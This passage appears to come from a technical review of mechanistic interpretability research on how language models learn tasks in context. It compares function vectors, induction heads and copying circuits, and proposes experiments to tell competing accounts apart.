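
- **Cross-condition generalisation** is the accuracy of a linear classifier that learns to distinguish the contexts under some conditions and then faces conditions that it has not seen. For example, it might learn from "baf" and be tested on "teq".
- **Parallelism** is the average cosine similarity between the changes that a switch of context produces under different conditions. It is 1 if the state always moves in the same direction.

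A two-dimensional example shows what they add to ordinary probing. Changing the context moves the state for "baf" from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The state for "teq" starts at (2, 0).

| State for "teq" after the switch | Classifier trained on both words | Trained on "baf", tested on "teq" | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 100% | 50% | 0 |

In the second case, a classifier trained on both words can separate the contexts by checking whether the first coordinate plus three times the second exceeds 2.5. But a classifier trained on "baf" checks only whether the second coordinate exceeds 0.5, so it misses the switch for "teq". Only the first case has a direction for context that applies to both words.

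Zeng and Wang tested 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Generalisation of the context across words was 85% in sessions where the model inferred the switch and 75% in sessions where it did not. Parallelism was 0.50 and 0.41 respectively. The representation of the words themselves hardly differed. Part of the gap may come from model size, because the comparison pools sessions from all the models, and larger models inferred the switch more often and tended to have more regular geometry.

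They therefore trained the models to predict sequences from the task, which raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 76% and also increased parallelism. Training models only to make these directions parallel, with no reward for predicting text, raised the share to 43%. Applying this training to the upper third of the layers raised accuracy on the first test after a switch by 21 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for the lower third.

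This is some of the best evidence that abstraction helps a model follow a rule. However, the training procedure sorted the states by the true context, the correct response and the outcome to compute the directions. The models may therefore have improved because training made the correct response easier to read, not because the context became more abstract. The study also used one layout throughout, so it tests abstraction from particular words but not from format.

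### Degrees of abstraction

These results concern different kinds of change, so calling an encoding "abstract" is too vague without saying which changes it survives. The table orders the results from the narrowest encoding to the broadest.

| What can change | Results at this degree |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed tokens) | The opening bracket that multiple-choice function vectors promote |
| The example words | Function vectors within one format; the context direction that Zeng and Wang measured |
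| The label words | The answers that Tao and colleagues transferred between sets of labels |
| Demonstrations or instructions | Most lexical task heads; only a minority of function-vector heads |
| Free answer or multiple choice | Concept vectors, with some trace of the format left |
| The language | Concept vectors for several relations; translation function vectors for the target language |

Cheng and Zhang's output templates would belong near the top of the table, since they allow changes in wording but not in the form of the answer. Zheng and colleagues' erasure of string length doesn't test the lower rows.

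The table's order is only approximate, and passing one test doesn't guarantee passing those above it. For instance, translation function vectors work across target languages, but Laiyk and colleagues didn't test them on multiple-choice questions. Parts of an encoding can also differ in how abstract they are. The French antonym vector contained both the relation "opposite", which applies in any language, and a push towards French.

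### A by-product, or part of the mechanism?

The encodings that best survive a change of format do not have the largest measured effect on the answer. One explanation is that the abstract encoding is a by-product of training on all kinds of text. The model may represent "opposite" in a general form because this helps it predict text elsewhere, but answer the query through a format-specific mechanism. The patching results fit this explanation, since concept-vector heads were never among the most effective heads, even when the donor and recipient had different formats.

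But patching may be the wrong test for these heads, because it starts from a prompt with a disrupted relation. The steering results suggest that concept vectors strengthen a relation that is already present, so they should have the least effect on a prompt without it. Restoring one head at a time can also miss heads that work only together, as in the AND gate described earlier.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads might either detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which then carry out the task, or serve as a backup that matters only when the main route fails. The two groups of heads lie in similar layers, which leaves less room for one to feed the other but doesn't rule it out.

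Removing heads while leaving the prompt intact is a better test. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, did this in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. The researchers ranked the heads by patching and by RSA, this time comparing German words, English words and symbols in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They then removed more and more heads from the top of each list and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads.

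| Heads removed | Largest extra loss compared with random heads | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest by patching (function-vector heads) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest by RSA (concept-vector heads) | 20.7 points | 19.5% |

Removing concept-vector heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models. This suggests that the concept-vector heads are not just a by-product or just a backup, since removing a backup should do little harm while the main route still works. Removing function-vector heads did about twice as much damage, even with fewer heads removed.

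A further test in Llama 3.1 70B shows that the abstract encoding isn't enough for good performance. When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads that attend mainly to repeated items, accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern every time from the remaining concept-vector heads.

It is still uncertain how much the concept-vector heads contribute by themselves. Removing a fifth of a model's heads is a drastic intervention. The two rankings also overlap more as the lists get longer, so some of the 20.7 points may come from heads on both lists.

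## How much of in-context learning does task encoding explain?

Removing attention heads can show that a model relies on them, but not that they encode a task. A model could answer many prompts correctly by copying the right piece of an earlier demonstration. If it does, task vectors and function vectors explain only part of in-context learning, and how much they explain varies by task.

### Copying without a rule

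The simplest kind of copying uses two attention heads in different layers, which together form an induction circuit. Suppose the input is "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", with one token per word. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information about the first "Mrs" to the state at "Dursley". At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "Dursley" and raise the probability of that word coming next. The circuit also works on random words, so it doesn't depend on the meaning of the text.

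*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made induction heads the leading explanation of in-context learning. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, this gap widened when induction heads appeared during training, and removing the heads narrowed it.

Exact copying can't explain every task. In "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", an induction head at the last arrow would find "Red" and "Green", the words that followed the earlier arrows, so it couldn't produce "Yellow". In text classification, however, the correct label has usually appeared already, and the model only has to copy it from the right demonstration.

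Cho, Kato and colleagues describe how a model could do this in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. They studied four Llama 3 and Falcon models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on six classification datasets with four demonstrations per prompt. The process has three steps:

1. The model encodes each text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, this encoding builds up over roughly the first 28 layers, and a simple linear classifier can read the class from it.
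2. Attention heads copy the encoding to the label token, so the state there holds both the text's meaning and the label.
3. Heads at the final position find the label tokens whose texts resemble the query, and copy their labels.

The second step does not depend on whether the label is right. When the researchers swapped in wrong labels, almost the same number of heads copied the text encodings to them. The model therefore stores which kind of text went with which label, whether or not the pairing follows a rule.

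This is close to the nearest-neighbour method described at the start. But the comparison depends on abstraction, because two reviews with no words in common count as similar only if the model encodes their sentiment. This abstraction is in how the model represents the inputs, and most of it comes from training. Cho and colleagues report that disabling the steps greatly reduces performance, though they found other mechanisms that produce the answer in parallel.

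### Removing each kind of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much each head attended from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. To find function-vector heads, they used the shuffled-label method of Todd and colleagues.

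In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the rest, the overlap was 5 to 15%. Yet the two scores are correlated. The typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, so removing induction heads can also remove heads that carry function vectors.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one kind while protecting the top 2% of the other. In a model with 1,024 heads, for example, they removed induction heads in ranked order but skipped any that were also among the 20 or so strongest function-vector heads. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over the task data, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt.

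Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads when the top function-vector heads could be removed along with them. When those heads were left in place, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still did serious damage when the top induction heads were left in place. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

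The older measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, gave the opposite result. Removing induction heads affected it more in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank in larger models. Long texts repeat many phrases, so a model that copies well predicts later tokens better. The measure is therefore a poor test of whether a model can learn a task from demonstrations.

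The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on correct answers in word tasks, but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. Function-vector heads should therefore matter more for new word tasks almost by construction. The result still shows that strong copying heads are mostly unnecessary for these tasks, as long as the function-vector heads remain.

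### Training a model to copy less

The two kinds of head may still depend on each other during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy first helps models develop the function-vector mechanism.

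Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. They trained one normally. For the other, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the context, which was 31.7% of the tokens. In "the cat sat and the cat ran", the second "cat" would be excluded because "the cat" had appeared before. The model still received these tokens as input but was not trained to predict them.

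The second model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on the attention pattern typical of induction heads, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. But it still developed function-vector heads, and they mattered for its answers. Among tasks whose answers are not in the query, 22 showed a statistically significant difference between the models, and the second model did better on 13 of them. When no demonstration shared the query's answer, it did better on 26 of 28. This last test favours a model that copies less, since copying a demonstrated answer is always wrong.

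*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports accuracy on each task with five demonstrations. The table shows some of the larger differences.

| Task | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 54.6% | 78.8% |
| Singular to plural | 62.0% | 77.1% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% |
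| News topic | 34.5% | 7.4% |
| Person to musical instrument | 23.7% | 1.4% |

Discouraging copying improved performance on tasks where each input has its own answer, but badly hurt it on tasks where a few answers recur. The model scored 15.8% on sentiment, far below what random guessing between two labels would give. It had probably learned to avoid words already in the prompt, including the labels.

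So a model can learn word relations from demonstrations without first becoming good at copying. The evidence is limited to small models with modest accuracy, and some copying remained. A stricter version, which excluded 52.5% of the tokens, did worse than the ordinary model on 17 of 24 tasks, though it also lost much useful training signal. Copying may also not be the only skill that can lead to in-context learning. Minegishi and colleagues, in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained models to infer a task from examples and found that they learned in several phases, with a different circuit in each.

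### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

The sentiment result fits an older distinction between two things that demonstrations provide. In 2022, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* found that random labels often do little harm. In 2023, Pan, Gao and colleagues varied the labels further and divided in-context learning into task recognition (working out which labels are possible) and task learning (working out from the demonstrations which inputs get which label).

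Recognizing the task is sometimes almost enough to perform it. When film reviews are labeled "positive" and "negative", the labels nearly identify the task, and the model has already learned in training what a positive review looks like. If the labels are 0 and 1 instead, it has to learn from the demonstrations which one means positive.

Yang, Cho and Inoue connected this division to particular attention heads. Each possible label has a direction in the model's output layer. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in the space spanned by those directions. Its learning score measures how much of that part points from the wrong labels towards the right one. Suppose "positive" has the direction (1, 0) and "negative" has (0, 1), and the right answer is "positive". A head that outputs (3, 3) promotes both labels equally, so it has a recognition score of 4.2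 and a learning score of zero. A head that outputs (1, −1) has a recognition score of 1.4 but the highest possible learning score.

The researchers also tested the division between learning heads and recognition heads by scrambling the letters of the demonstration texts, so that "I like it" became "tkl iieI". The labels were still visible, but the model could no longer learn which texts they went with. Disabling the learning heads then made almost no difference, while disabling the recognition heads still greatly impaired performance.

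When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones, such as 0 and 1, the learning heads mattered as before, but the recognition heads hardly did. This is odd if recognition heads identify possible labels in general, since the model still has to recognise 0 and 1. Some of these heads may instead promote particular words, such as "positive" and "negative".

Induction heads were mostly recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning. Disabling them made the model give answers that were not labels. The apparent conflict with Yin and Steinhardt may arise because Yang, Cho and Inoue did not exclude function-vector heads from the heads they disabled, and because they used classification tasks, where copying supplies the possible answers. A model trained to avoid copying would lose this help, which could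 explain its poor score on sentiment.

The distinction also changes what a successful task vector shows. Adding the summed outputs of recognition heads to prompts with only a query raised accuracy close to the level with demonstrations. Vectors from learning heads raised it less. So for these classification tasks, a vector can succeed by conveying mainly the set of labels, while the model uses knowledge from training to classify the inputs. Vectors from learning heads worked better when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of answers.

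### A vector that selects a procedure

Even when a vector conveys more than labels, it may not contain the rule. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied patterns of three arbitrary words. Under the ABA rule the third word repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. A prompt might contain "lamp^river^lamp" followed by "stone^glass^", which the model must complete. The words change every time, so the model can't rely on known associations between them.

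Earlier work identified three groups of attention heads for this task. Abstraction heads act at the third word of each demonstration and represent it by its role, as A or B. Symbolic induction heads act at the final position and continue the pattern of roles, much as an ordinary induction head continues a pattern of words. Retrieval heads then retrieve the word that fills the predicted role.

Wessel tracked these heads as the number of demonstrations grew. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on ABA rose from 17% with one demonstration to 99% with ten. The leading heads in each group stayed largely the same, but their effect on the answer grew up to eightfold. Demonstrations seem to strengthen a circuit already in the weights rather than assemble a new one.

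Copying activations gave similar evidence. Wessel copied the outputs of 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads from a prompt with ten demonstrations into a prompt with none. Accuracy rose from 1% to 56% on ABA and from about 8% to 73% on ABB. Given the same query, the model answered with the query's first or second word depending on whether the copied outputs came from an ABA or ABB prompt.

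Wessel then built a function vector for each rule from 29 heads and added it at layer 12, again with no demonstrations.

| Intervention | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

The vector largely replaces the symbolic induction heads, but it can't replace the retrieval heads. Like other function vectors, it doesn't contain the answer to the query, and it may not describe how to find it. It only has to indicate "first" or "second", and later heads can then find the answer. On this reading, the vector selects a procedure held in the weights rather than containing the rule itself.

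The drop to 13% doesn't establish this. A vector that spelled out the whole rule would also need something to fetch the word from the prompt, so removing the retrieval heads would harm it too. The circuit can follow either rule before any demonstrations are given, as long as it gets the right signal, and this is better evidence. The small transformers that memorised their training chains also used a task vector to select a stored rule. The idea also explains why function vectors work best on tasks that a model can already do to some extent.

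Another reason for caution about ordinary prompts is that Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it. At its natural strength, the vector reached only 2% on ABA, and at five times that strength it reached 22%. Copying only the symbolic induction heads' outputs, each at its own layer and natural strength, gave 31%, so some of the shortfall may come from averaging the outputs and adding them all at one layer.

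A signal that only selects a procedure can still be abstract. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the symbolic induction heads' outputs from a donor prompt into a prompt with one demonstration raised accuracy on ABA from about 60% to 83%, whether or not the two prompts used the same words. In Gemma, donors with different words produced about two thirds of the improvement that donors with the same words did, so the signal depended partly on the words.

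### A map of the words: mechanism or by-product?

The seemingly strongest evidence that models form structured representations in context comes from a different task. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The model had to continue the walk with a word next to the last one.

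As the walk got longer, the model's accuracy rose sharply. Park and colleagues also averaged the states for each word in a late layer, and the 16 averages formed a recognisable grid when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most. The grid appeared shortly before accuracy rose, and they concluded that this reorganisation lets the model do the task. They also argued that simple memorisation of seen neighbours did not match the accuracy curve.

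Arditi offered a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, then "bird" is a valid next word whenever "apple" returns, so an induction circuit can do the task without a map. Removing the top four induction heads reduced accuracy from about 90% to 60%, and removing the top 32 reduced it to 40%. Removing 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The grid remained after the induction heads were removed, but not after 32 previous-token heads were removed.

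The previous-token heads could create the grid by accident. They add information about the preceding word to each state, and in this task the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over a long walk, the state for word i becomes roughly

ẽ(i) = e(i) + average of e(j) over the neighbours j of i

where e(i) is the word's original vector. Suppose the original vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles. For two adjacent words in the middle of the grid, each with four neighbours, the cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.4. For two middle words that are diagonal to each other, it rises only to 0.1. Words at opposite corners stay at 0. Arditi applied this single step to random vectors, and a plot of the results showed a clear grid. The step doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk, since the previous-token heads are active from the start.

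However, removing a by-product should not reduce accuracy. Ransome (2026) removed three directions that held most of the map, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5% (*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*). Removing three random directions had no effect. Removing both the map directions and the two strongest copying heads did more damage than removing either alone.

The directions therefore matter, but perhaps not because they form a map. An induction head finds where to copy from by checking which word came before each position. If the map comes from information about previous words, deleting the map could also delete the information that induction heads need to find the right position.

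Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model both copies and infers the structure. They used prompts made from walks on a grid or a ring, and transferred the model's state at the final position from one kind of prompt (the donor) to the other (the recipient). In the late layers, this almost completely switched the model's preference to the donor's graph, even for pairs of neighbours that had never appeared in the recipient prompt. But both prompts ended on the same word, so the transferred state may already have contained the prediction for the donor prompt, which the model could have produced by ordinary copying.

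Their other test is harder to explain that way. They computed the average difference between states from grid walks and from ring walks, and added a multiple of it to new ring prompts. This closed 45% of the gap between the model's preferences for the two graphs, while a random vector and a vector computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The effect was much weaker for specific pairs that were not in the prompt, which suggests the model depends heavily on the pairs in the prompt.

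A model with a usable map should be able to answer other questions with it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models continued a walk reliably, but struggled when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from their answer, even though the map was just as clear in both cases. An induction circuit would have this problem, because the last token before the answer is no longer a word from the walk.

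Lepori and colleagues also added demonstrations of a new rule, such as "give the word two steps down". The best accuracy on the four-by-four grid was about 40%. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could learn the rule when they had the positions in a usable form. As with probing, finding a structure in a model's states doesn't show how far the model can use it.

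### Where the description fits

"Abstract task encoding" fairly describes how models handle familiar word relations, such as past tense or plurals, if it means a signal that selects a relation the model has already learned. The answer is not in the prompt, the ability remains when training discourages copying, and removing function-vector heads impairs it. The signal is abstract in that it doesn't depend on the particular example words, though it often depends on the format. The description also fits the ABA and ABB patterns, where the model copies its answer from the prompt but a rule about roles determines which word it copies.

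Task encoding explains text classification less well. With familiar labels, the demonstrations may provide little more than the list of possible answers, and the model classifies the text using what it learned in training. With arbitrary labels, the model can retrieve the label of a similar demonstration without representing what separates the classes. In both cases it encodes the texts abstractly, but it may not encode the task as a whole. For repeated text and random walks, copying explains most of the performance, and task encoding adds little to the explanation.

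It is least clear how models handle rules that are new to them, like the word-length rule. Copying the answer from the most similar demonstration would work for very short and very long words but fail near the cut-off. Selecting a known procedure would work only if the model already had one for the rule. Other strategies are also possible. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on algebra problems in which the meaning of each symbol changed from prompt to prompt. The models learned to copy answers where they could, but also to recognise the identity element and to rule out answers from the wrong group.

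## Which experiments would tell the accounts apart?

Many results on task vectors and answer positions fit more than one account, because each experiment changed only one site, one layer or one kind of prompt. An experiment can separate the accounts only if at least one of them rules out a possible outcome. This requires stating the accounts more strictly, especially what they predict for the layers before a task vector appears.

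On the one-vector account, the final position computes the rule by attending to the words of the demonstrations. From some middle layer on, its state holds all the information from the demonstrations that is needed to produce the answer. On the spread account, the answer positions hold the task information, and the final position keeps attending to them until it has computed the answer. On the pooled account, the answer positions hold the task information in the lower layers, and attention heads then merge it at the final position into one vector that works for any query.

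Hendel and colleagues do not say where the rule is before the task vector forms. If the one-vector account allowed the answer positions to hold the rule first, it would be the same as the pooled account, so the table gives the predictions of the strict versions.

| Test | One vector | Spread over examples | Spread, then pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the state at the final position | Transfers the rule from the middle layers on | Transfers little of the rule at any layer | Transfers the rule after pooling |
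| Copy one answer position | Changes one label at most | Moves the scores slightly towards the donor's rule | Moves them slightly before pooling, not after |
| Copy all answer positions | Transfers labels without the rule | Transfers the rule until the answer has formed | Transfers the rule before pooling only |
| Cut attention to the demonstrations from some layer on | Harmless well before the answer has formed | Harmless only once the answer has formed | Harmless from the pooling layer on |
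| Replace more and more demonstrations | The old rule weakens but the new one never takes over | The new rule takes over | The new rule takes over, in the lower layers only |
| Make the rule more complex | The model fails wherever every single vector fails | The model succeeds where every single vector fails | The model fails wherever every single vector fails |
| Change the format but not the rule | An abstract vector still works | Abstract pieces still work together | The pooled vector may work where the pieces do not |

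The last row tests how abstract the encoding is at each site and does not distinguish between the accounts. An account could hold for one task but not another, so each test should include both a familiar relation, such as countries and their capitals, and a new rule, such as one based on word length.

### Copying into three kinds of prompt

The first three rows need the same set of recipient prompts. A prompt without demonstrations tests whether the copied states supply everything the model needs. A prompt with random labels already shows the layout and the possible answers, so the copied states need to supply only the rule. A prompt that demonstrates a competing task tests whether the copied states can override it. Zheng and colleagues inserted their local and global vectors into different kinds of prompt, so the scores are hard to compare. Copying the states from every site into every recipient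 prompt would make the scores comparable.

A prompt without demonstrations has no answer positions to overwrite. The researcher can put filler, such as "_ is _.", where the demonstrations would be, and use the same filler prompt for all the sites. The researcher should also report how the model performs on each recipient without a patch.

This test needs results for every layer, because the accounts differ on how success at each site changes with depth. Researchers often report only the best layer. Xiong and colleagues, for example, averaged states over 100 prompts with 60 demonstrations each, tried every layer on 100 queries, and kept the one with the highest accuracy, which is a good way to find a working vector.

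The copied vector should also come from several different queries. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that the standard results on task and function vectors do not by themselves show whether the task direction is fixed or depends on the input. If a vector works only for queries like the donor's, it isn't the θ of the single-location formula.

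Accuracy is a crude measure for the competing task. Gibson and colleagues used a stricter one with their small transformer. They calculated the output distribution of an ideal predictor that took its rule from one sequence and its current state from another, then compared the patched model's output with that whole distribution.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the donor prompt follows the length rule, "1 if the word has more than five letters", and the recipient prompt follows the first-letter rule, "1 if the word begins with a vowel". Each prompt has eight demonstrations in the same layout. The test queries are words on which the rules disagree, such as "apple" (0 by length, 1 by first letter) and "rabbit" (1 by length, 0 by first letter).

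Under the length rule, the donor's query and the test query should have the same answer only half the time. A patch that transfers the donor's answer without its rule will then score 50%, as will a patch that destroys the recipient's rule without replacing it. Only scores well above 50% are evidence that the patch transferred the rule.

The table gives invented percentages of answers that follow the length rule, for a 32-layer model in which any pooling happens around layer 12.

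| Patch (all numbers invented) | One vector | Spread over examples | Spread, then pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Final position, layer 8 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One answer position, layer 8 | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| All answer positions, layer 8 | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Final position, layer 16 | 85% | 15% | 85% |
| One answer position, layer 16 | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| All answer positions, layer 16 | 10% | 80% | 10% |

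Identifying the pooled account takes more than one row. Copying all the answer positions at layer 8 distinguishes it from the one-vector account, and either of the larger patches at layer 16 distinguishes it from the spread account.

The one-vector column shows 50% because, on that account, the answer positions hold only labels. Copying them gives the recipient's words labels that belonged to other words, so the labels become random. The test separates the accounts only if the two prompts use different demonstration words. With the same words, copying the labels alone would produce eight correct demonstrations of the length rule, so every account would predict that the patch succeeds.

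Existing results cover part of this table. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang replaced all the demonstration tokens and found that transfer from uppercase to repetition was highest at layer 8 and had mostly disappeared by layer 16. The pooled account predicts this fall, but so does the spread account if the model had already formed its answer by layer 16. Copying the final position in the same prompts, with a different query in the donor, would show whether the rule had moved there between those layers.

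### Cutting attention to the demonstrations

The attention test removes the model's access to the demonstrations without editing the states directly. The researcher blocks the final position from attending to the demonstrations from a chosen layer on, and repeats this with each layer as the starting point. The query's tokens can also pass information from the demonstrations to the final position, so the researcher should block their access as well.

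Every account predicts success after the cut once the model has formed its answer, so success alone doesn't tell them apart. The useful measurement is the gap between the layer from which the cut does no harm and the later layer at which the answer has formed. The one-vector and pooled accounts predict a clear gap, during which the final position holds the rule but not yet the answer, while the spread account predicts almost no gap.

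Sia and colleagues ran a version of this test in their translation experiment. Besides the LLaMA models, they tested GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) and BLOOM (3 billion). The cut stopped doing much harm around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo and between layers 15 and 20 of 30 in BLOOM. The change was abrupt, with jumps in the middle of the network of over 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

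Their control, which also blocked attention to the sentence being translated, came close to measuring the gap. With both blocked, the models needed access until a much later layer, and GPT-Neo and LLaMA never returned to their normal performance. The models therefore stopped needing the examples while they still needed the sentence, which counts against the spread account for translation.

The translation test is weaker evidence for a single vector. All the tokens of the sentence remained visible, so the task information could have been spread over them. The models could still attend to the examples in the layers below the cut while generating each word, so they may have gathered the information again each time. They had also partly learned translation in training. The same test on the length rule would be more informative, because the models can get that rule only from the examples.

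### More demonstrations, harder rules and new formats

A researcher can count how many sites matter by replacing whole demonstrations one at a time and recording the log-odds of the donor's answer against the recipient's. If each demonstration adds equal evidence, the log-odds will rise in a straight line and cross zero. If the model needs all the demonstrations together, the log-odds will barely move until the last replacement. If the answer positions hold only labels, the log-odds will rise towards zero and stop there, because the replacements remove support for the old rule without adding any for the new one.

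The complexity test compares how well the model follows increasingly complex rules from demonstrations and from a single vector. One could start with the length rule, then require a long word that begins with a vowel, then add a condition on the last letter. The labels and layout stay the same, and the test includes only rules the model can follow from demonstrations. On the one-vector and pooled accounts, everything the answer needs from the demonstrations passes through one vector, so some vector must work for each of these rules. If none does, both accounts are wrong for that rule.

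*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* confirmed that extracted vectors fail on high-rank mappings, but this does not show that no vector would work, because a better extraction method might succeed. The test should therefore include vectors trained directly for each rule and, for comparison, patches at all the answer positions.

For the format test, the two prompts should differ in both rule and format. Suppose the donor uses the length rule with 0 and 1, and the recipient uses the vowel rule with "no" and "yes". For the query "apple", each combination gives a different output:

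| | Donor's labels | Recipient's labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Length rule (donor)** | 0 | no |
| **Vowel rule (recipient)** | 1 | yes |

Only the answer "no" shows that the rule has transferred without its labels. Cheng and Zhang's format tests could not show this because they kept the operation the same in both prompts. In one test, writing a letter count as "5" did not transfer to prompts that used "five". In another, repeating a word with a space between the copies transferred in 90% of cases to prompts that used a comma.

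### Information that the model does not use

The table of predictions has no row for probing, because a probe could succeed at the answer positions and the final position under all three accounts. Tracking a probe's accuracy across layers doesn't help much either. At the first token of the query, the accuracy of Cheng and Zhang's probe rose from chance in the earliest layer to 83% at layer 12, but attention may have brought in information that the model then didn't use.

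### Damage that later layers repair

Tests that remove a component can miss its role, because the model may use the component and still do well without it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated, even in models that had not been trained with parts randomly switched off. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual attention heads in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million tokens of text, and found that the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads.

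Backup components are hard to find by removing one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three main heads and eight backup heads for a name-completion task. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone placed a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking them by how much their importance grew once the main heads were removed raised this to 94%.

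It is less clear why models compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that later components were already opposing the removed one, so their opposition disappears with it and nothing new switches on. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured both effects in GPT-2 XL after removing ten heads that retrieve information. The model recovered 0.97 points of answer score, 0.51 of which came from a change in components outside the group known for suppression. This doesn't rule out the first explanation, since some of those components may also have been opposing the removed heads.

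A pooled rule could look spread out if the model compensates for damage. Suppose the model normally answers from a pooled vector, but later heads attend to the demonstrations again when that vector is damaged. Damaging the vector would then do little harm. A better test would also block later attention to the demonstrations in the same run. If either change alone is harmless but the model can't answer correctly with both, the demonstrations were serving as a backup.

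### States that the model never produces

A patch can also succeed in a way that the model never does by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often produce states unlike any natural ones. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.4 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use.

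Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on ordinary test prompts, so the researchers could tell which patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they tried to detect misleading successes by measuring how far the patched state was from natural ones, but this did worse than chance. The states behind misleading successes were often closer to natural ones than the states behind genuine successes.

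The results depended heavily on the patching method. When Liu and Chen patched along a trained direction, 81 to 100% of successes on the pronoun task went through the planted routes, except when those routes kept every unit within its normal range. In unmodified models, successful patches of a whole state showed no sign of relying on abnormal activity. But the check caught 80 to 94% of misleading successes when individual units left their normal range, and at most 2.6% when only their combination was unusual. It also covered only feed-forward units at the final position, and none of the tasks involved learning a rule from demonstrations.

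These results favour copying whole states from single runs. They also give reason to be cautious about trained vectors, which the complexity test needs, and about greatly enlarged ones, such as the function vector that Wessel multiplied by 25. A trained vector can show that the later layers are able to follow a rule from one vector, but not that they normally do.

Averaging can produce unnatural states as well. If half of a task's prompts give the state (1, 1) and half give (1, −1), the average is (1, 0), which no prompt produces. If the second number encoded the label order, the average loses that information. Averaging can also create structure, as when the averaged states for words in a random walk formed a grid. Reporting results for single prompts alongside the averages would show how much the findings depend on averaging.

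### Heads that work against the right answer

Removing a group of components can have no effect because the effects of its members cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four demonstrations followed by an unanswered pair, as in "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", where the answer is A if the two numbers add up to more than 7. One family of rules compared numbers, as in this example, and the other depended on whether their sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

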